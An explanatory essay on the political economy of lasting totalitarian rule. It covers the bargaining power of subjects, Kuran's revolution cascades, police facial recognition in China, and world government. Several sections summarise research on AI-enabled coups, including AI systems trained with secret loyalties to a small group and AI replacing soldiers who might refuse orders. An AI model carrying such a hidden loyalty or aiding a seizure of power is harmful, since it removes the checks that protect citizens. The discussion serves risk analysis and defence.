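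Future people cannot report their interests, or accept or refuse a bargain. A trustee could report for them under the Clarke-Groves rule, but that rule encourages honesty because anyone who reports a value risks paying the fee, so a trustee who paid nothing could report any value. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and can require them to respond to recommendations but cannot overrule them.

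Governments can pass part of the cost of safety on to future people by borrowing. Later taxpayers repay the debt, but only if they exist. This makes restraint cheaper for the people who have to agree to it today, although later taxpayers have no say in whether the money is spent well.

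## The political economy of lasting totalitarian rule

A government that taxes carbon dioxide or limits its missiles protects its own members along with everyone else, so it has at least some reason to act. Totalitarian rulers would lose by removing the danger of lasting totalitarianism, because they would have to give up their hold on power.

In principle, a dictator's subjects could pay him to leave. Suppose he and his circle gain $50 billion a year from power, and their rule costs 100 million subjects $5,000 each, or $500 billion in total. By the Coase theorem, the two sides should agree on a payment between those amounts. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu explains why they rarely do. Contracts need a state to enforce them, and here the parties are trading control of the state itself. A dictator who gets the money first can stay in power, and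 one who leaves first cannot stop the next government from taking the money back. In 2003 Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, gave up power in return for a safe home in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison, which probably made other dictators less willing to trust such deals.

Research on dictatorship concentrates on what rulers need from other people. People have some bargaining power if a ruler cannot do without their work, loyalty or obedience.

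### Income, loyalty and the threat of revolt

A ruler who expects to keep taxing his subjects has a reason not to ruin them. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) compares a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who seizes a territory and taxes it. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects apparently preferred his heavy taxes to raids by roving gangs. A stationary bandit leaves people enough to keep them working and pays for public goods that raise the income he taxes. If he takes a third of national income, he will spend on public goods until the last dollar raises that income by $3, because $1 of it comes back to him. Further spending would still benefit his subjects, but it would cost him more than he got back in taxes.

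Suppose output is 100 without taxes and falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. A dictator who wants as much revenue as possible sets a rate of 50 percent, which halves output. A democratic majority that earned 40 percent of all income might also tax everyone for its own benefit, but it would do best with a rate of about 17 percent because it would lose some of its own earnings as output fell.

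A ruler's expected time in power also affects whether seizing property brings in more than taxing it. If a factory worth 100 yields 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years gains more by seizing it, while one who expects to last twenty gains more by taxing it. This complicates efforts to reduce existential risk, because the most secure dictators have the best reason to look after the economy. Olson thought uncertainty about succession prevents most autocracies from performing well for more than a generation.

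Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of this argument treats the dictator as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson allowed for rulers who spend their revenue on armies, prestige and conquest. But rulers willing to starve millions of taxpayers for an ideology are a serious problem for the theory, and totalitarian rulers are the most likely to do this.

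Rulers also need enough support to stay in office. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argues that a dictator's power comes from repression and loyalty. A "tinpot" dictator wants just enough power to survive and enjoy the job. If power equals repression times loyalty and he needs 100 units of power, he can use 10 of each. If a good harvest then raises loyalty to 20, he can cut repression to 5. A totalitarian ruler wants as much power as possible, so he represses more when loyalty rises. Both struggle to tell how loyal people are, because frightened people praise the ruler whatever they think, a problem Wintrobe calls the dictator's dilemma.

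A ruler's survival in power depends far more on the loyalty of a few people than on that of the rest. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, distinguishes the winning coalition, whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, from the selectorate, the larger group from which the ruler could choose the coalition's members. A ruler with $100 million to spend can give $100,000 to each member of a coalition of 1,000 officers and officials. Divided among a coalition of 20 million voters, the same money comes to $5 each, so the ruler would gain more support by spending it on clean water for everyone.

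Small coalitions are also easier to keep loyal when the selectorate is large. If the ruler picks 1,000 supporters from a million candidates, a supporter who helps a rival to power has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition. With only 2,000 candidates, the chance is 1 in 2, and the ruler has to pay more to prevent defections. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone found in 2008 that much of the book's statistical evidence weakens after accounting for other features of democracy. Still, the theory captures an important limit on even the most powerful dictators, who need somebody to command the guards.

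People outside the coalition can threaten to revolt. Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that this threat can force an elite to share power permanently, because temporary concessions are not enough. Suppose total income is 100 a year, of which citizens receive 20. They could get 50 a year after a revolt, but can organise one only in a crisis, which happens one year in ten. Even if the elite handed over all its income during each crisis, citizens would receive only 28 a year on average, because the elite would stop sharing once the crisis passed. Giving citizens the vote makes a promise of future income more credible. If democracy gave citizens 55 a year and left the elite with 45, citizens would have no reason to revolt. But the elite would rather keep its 80 by force if repression cost it less than 35 a year.

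Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, fits this account. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies near the rural riots of 1830 were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

### How a revolt can start from almost nothing

In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled the country sixteen months later. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) reports that in the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted it would succeed. Lenin likewise told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks.

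Kuran's explanation is that people hide their opposition while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. People gain protection and company from the side they publicly support, and they gain more as that side grows. But they also dislike pretending. Let S be the share of people who openly oppose the government, and x a person's private support for the opposition, from 0 to 1. A simple version of Kuran's model gives that person

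(1 − S) + (1 − x) for supporting the government

S + x for supporting the opposition

The person therefore joins the opposition when S + x reaches 1. Someone with x = 0.8 waits until 20 percent of the population is protesting. One person's protest hardly affects the outcome, so people in the model do not consider whether the revolution would be good for them.

Now divide a society into ten equal groups and start with nobody protesting.

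| Private support for the opposition in the ten groups | Final share protesting |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0% |
| **1.0**, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 90% |
| **1.0**, 0.9, **0.7**, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 20% |

In the first society, the angriest groups would protest if 10 percent of people were already protesting, but nobody starts. In the second, one group is slightly angrier and protests alone. That brings in the group at 0.9, which brings in the group at 0.8, and so on until only the government's firmest supporters remain. In the third, protest stops spreading at 20 percent because no other group is willing to join. The second society's average private support differs from that of each of the others by only 0.01, and all three look equally calm before the first protest.

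Kuran measures a society's revolutionary potential as the size of the shift to opposition that a revolution would bring, minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start it. The first society scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although nobody in it is protesting. If a rumour convinced people that a tenth of the population was about to protest, 90 percent would end up doing so. Hunger or injustice is not enough by itself to start a revolution, because people can be miserable and still expect to protest alone.

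The theory implies that a calm dictatorship may be close to collapse, which is a good reason to doubt that any existing regime is permanent. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe private opinions beforehand. *Now out of Never* applies it to the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe, where people had misled even one another about the chance of a successful uprising. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues instead that the communist establishment brought down its own system, and compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in a bank run. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* considers this overstated. The two explanations overlap, because a bank run is also a cascade in which people act on what they expect others to do. They differ mainly over whether citizens or officials lost their fear first.

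### How technology could remove the checks

Each of these theories identifies something rulers have always had to get from other people or could never fully control, but technology could change that.

| Theory | What limits the ruler | What could remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Subjects must be willing to work | Machines that produce the income |
| Wintrobe | Fear hides what people think | Systems that infer opinions from private behaviour |
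| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Officers and officials can defect | AI that does their jobs |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | Repression is expensive | Automated policing |
| Kuran | Anyone might start a cascade | Surveillance that finds the first protesters |

Surveillance could prevent a revolution by deterring only the people who would protest first. In the second society in the earlier table, suppose the police can identify protesters and impose a penalty of 0.2 on each. Every group then waits for 10 percentage points more opposition than before. The angriest group no longer starts protesting alone, so the other eight never join.

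In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether police use of facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They combined news reports of about 9,300 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the level of a province) was one standard deviation higher, its agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Local conditions might have caused both, so they also looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather and found an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

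It is harder to measure whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather favoured it. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, nor did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. Police departments also hired fewer people after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

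The companies benefited as well. Within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, they had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus funded innovation that made further repression easier.

The estimate for AI without cameras is only moderately reliable, since two of its four versions are significant at the 10 percent level but not at 5 percent. Although the weather was random, police did not buy AI at random, so prefectures with more police AI may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Preventing a local protest is much easier than making a regime permanent. However, the contracts date from 2013 to 2019, and police can now buy far more capable systems.

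### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that industrial countries needed educated and capable citizens to remain competitive, which helped democracies to flourish. Advanced AI could reverse this, according to *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, a 2025 podcast. If machines produced nearly all output, a strike would not harm the ruler. If machines also did the fighting, a revolt could not win over the army. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, citizens could no longer threaten anything that the elite would make concessions to avoid.

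Oil offers a partial test. Oil revenue frees rulers from taxing their people, though even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers and police. The evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them more authoritarian.

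People could lose their bargaining power without becoming poor. If AI multiplied output a hundredfold, a ruler could pay everyone their present income with 1 percent of that output. But the ruler could stop paying at any time.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might reach this position, even in an established democracy. Today a coup needs many people to cooperate. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 80 percent chance of cooperating. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1 percent. If AI reduced the number needed to two, the chance would be 64 percent. Refusals by commanders have stopped real coups. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners failed within three days, partly because commanders would not attack the Russian parliament.

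Forethought describes three ways AI could make coups easier. Leaders could replace people who might refuse an order with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into an AI system that the government or army later comes to depend on. And a few insiders could keep the best systems for themselves, gaining an advantage in weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), Davidson adds that they might subvert an existing army, build their own, or win an election and then use AI to remove the limits on their power.

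Nobody has staged a coup like this, so the argument rests on what AI might soon be able to do. It also assumes that the plotters' opponents lack equally capable AI. A coup would be much harder if courts, legislators and rival companies had similar systems. Developers could also train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would preserve the protection that reluctant soldiers now provide. But developers would have to decide which orders count as unlawful, and the AI might also refuse orders from a legitimate government.

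### World government as danger and as remedy

Some dictatorships might outlast every check within their own borders and still fall behind foreign rivals. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) argues that world government would be so dangerous because it would have no freer rival to learn from or fear. A draft of the chapter at Econlib explains that totalitarian states have to keep up with freer ones, so they must expose future leaders to outside influences that may weaken their belief in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, had travelled in western Europe before he led the Soviet Union.

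Caplan's 5 percent chance of a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years is an average over different political futures. The chance is 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 percent if it falls to one. These are guesses, but they show that Caplan thinks unification greatly increases the risk. Leaving aside cases in between, they imply roughly a 20 percent chance that the world unites.

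Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the opposite case, that comprehensive surveillance and effective global governance would protect against many dangers from destructive new technologies. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and warns that one may be black, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation by default. For example, a nuclear bomb might have been easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. If 1 person in a million would use such a weapon, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Even if police had a 99.999 percent chance of stopping each one, there would be an 8 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

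The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis lets a small chance of catastrophe outweigh political liberty and technological progress. But a comment on the essay points out that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance. The case for these measures is only as strong as the probability that a "black ball" exists, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

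The most serious conflict between remedies for the four threats is that a world authority could enforce limits on emissions, warheads and AI without relying on voluntary treaties, but could also make totalitarian rule harder to end. Its surveillance would deprive protesters of the secrecy they rely on in Kuran's account, and its monopoly of force would remove the foreign rivals that Caplan sees as a threat to totalitarian regimes.

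A rough calculation suggests that the case for world government depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. With Caplan's figures, uniting the world raises the chance of lasting totalitarianism by about 25 percentage points over a thousand years. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent a century without a world government and 5 percent with one, the chance of surviving a thousand years also rises by 25 points, from 35 to 60 percent. World government is then worthwhile if life under totalitarianism is better than extinction. If the risk of extinction is only 1 percent a century, halving it gains less than 5 points, and world government is worthwhile only if totalitarianism destroys less than about a fifth of the future's value. People with the same views on totalitarianism can therefore disagree about world government because they expect different dangers from technology.

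The calculation treats global control as all or nothing, which exaggerates the conflict between preventing catastrophe and avoiding tyranny. Inspectors can monitor uranium or advanced chips without running the police, and countries that sign a treaty keep their own armies and can leave. Because countries can leave, treaties prevent catastrophe less reliably, but they are also less likely to lead to tyranny. Such treaties suit dangers that require rare materials or large factories. They would do little against a weapon that anyone could make at home, so Bostrom's argument is strongest for such weapons.

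### Constitutional limits and divided force

A constitution can help people act together, even though it cannot enforce itself. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that citizens can restrain a ruler only if they agree on what counts as a violation. Unlike a gradual loss of rights, a clear breach such as a cancelled election gives people a reason to expect others to protest. In Kuran's model, this may push the expected opposition past the tipping point.

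Constitutional limits on rulers depend largely on reluctant soldiers and protesting crowds, both of which AI might make irrelevant. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers did little to stop legislators, who got inside and voted the decree down within three hours, and the president withdrew it before dawn. Constitutional limits have held less well elsewhere. Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in 2020 that about a third of the presidents who had reached the end of their permitted time in office since 2000 tried to stay longer. Popular resistance was more effective than courts in stopping them.

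A would-be dictator has to win over more people when control of armed force is divided. Many governments keep presidential guards or interior troops separate from the army for this reason. Erica De Bruin found in 2018 that such counterweights make coup attempts less likely to succeed, but creating a new one raises the risk of an attempt within the following year, as officers act before they lose influence. Dictators also divide their forces, so the method protects whoever is already in power.

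Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, that AI projects share their best models with more than one institution, and that auditors look for secret loyalties. Suppose a government has three suppliers, each with a 5 percent chance of being secretly disloyal. If a coup needs all three, the chance that enough suppliers are disloyal is about 0.01 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single supplier. But if any one of them could seize power alone, that chance rises to 14 percent. Dividing control therefore helps only if no single part can seize power alone and the suppliers do not share staff, training data or an owner. Having more independent developers may also make the race to build AI more dangerous.

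### Foreign rivals, emigration and sanctions

Competition between states has a good record against tyranny. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, and the West's wealth embarrassed the Soviet bloc. The effect on people's beliefs is less certain. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with their regime than those who could not, apparently because it entertained them. Caplan's argument is mainly about future leaders, who may respond differently. But competition also drives arms races, and a dictator with a decisive lead in AI would have no effective rival.

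Freedom to leave restrains rulers who need taxpayers. In the earlier tax example, suppose emigration makes output proportional to the square of the share people keep, so that a 50 percent tax cuts output to a quarter of what it would be without the tax. The rate that raises the most revenue then drops from 50 to 33 percent. Roughly 3 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border to Austria in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left, and protests grew among those who stayed.

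But emigration can also remove a regime's opponents, as when Cuba let about 125,000 people leave in 1980. Emigration helps only if other countries admit the people who leave, and it puts no pressure on a ruler whose income comes from machines. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that a world government would leave people nowhere to go. Even so, open borders and safe refuge are among the few remedies that free countries can provide without the dictator's consent.

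Sanctions are another tool, but their record is poor. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that about a third of 204 cases were at least partly successful. Robert Pape had re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five. Wintrobe's model suggests one reason. If sanctions halve the loyalty a tinpot dictator commands, he has to double repression to keep the same power. A totalitarian ruler who loses loyalty may repress less, because repression now brings him less power. But it is hard for outsiders to tell which kind of ruler they face. In 2009 Dursun Peksen found that economic sanctions usually worsened governments' treatment of their citizens.

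Restricting particular technologies is more promising, because it raises the cost of repression without making everyone poorer. Countries could refuse to sell a regime advanced chips or surveillance systems, although it might buy them from another autocracy or make its own. Such restrictions help most while the ruler still depends on officers who can refuse orders and workers who can strike. Once machines have replaced both, a shortage of new chips may slow the regime's growth without giving anyone inside the country the means to remove it.
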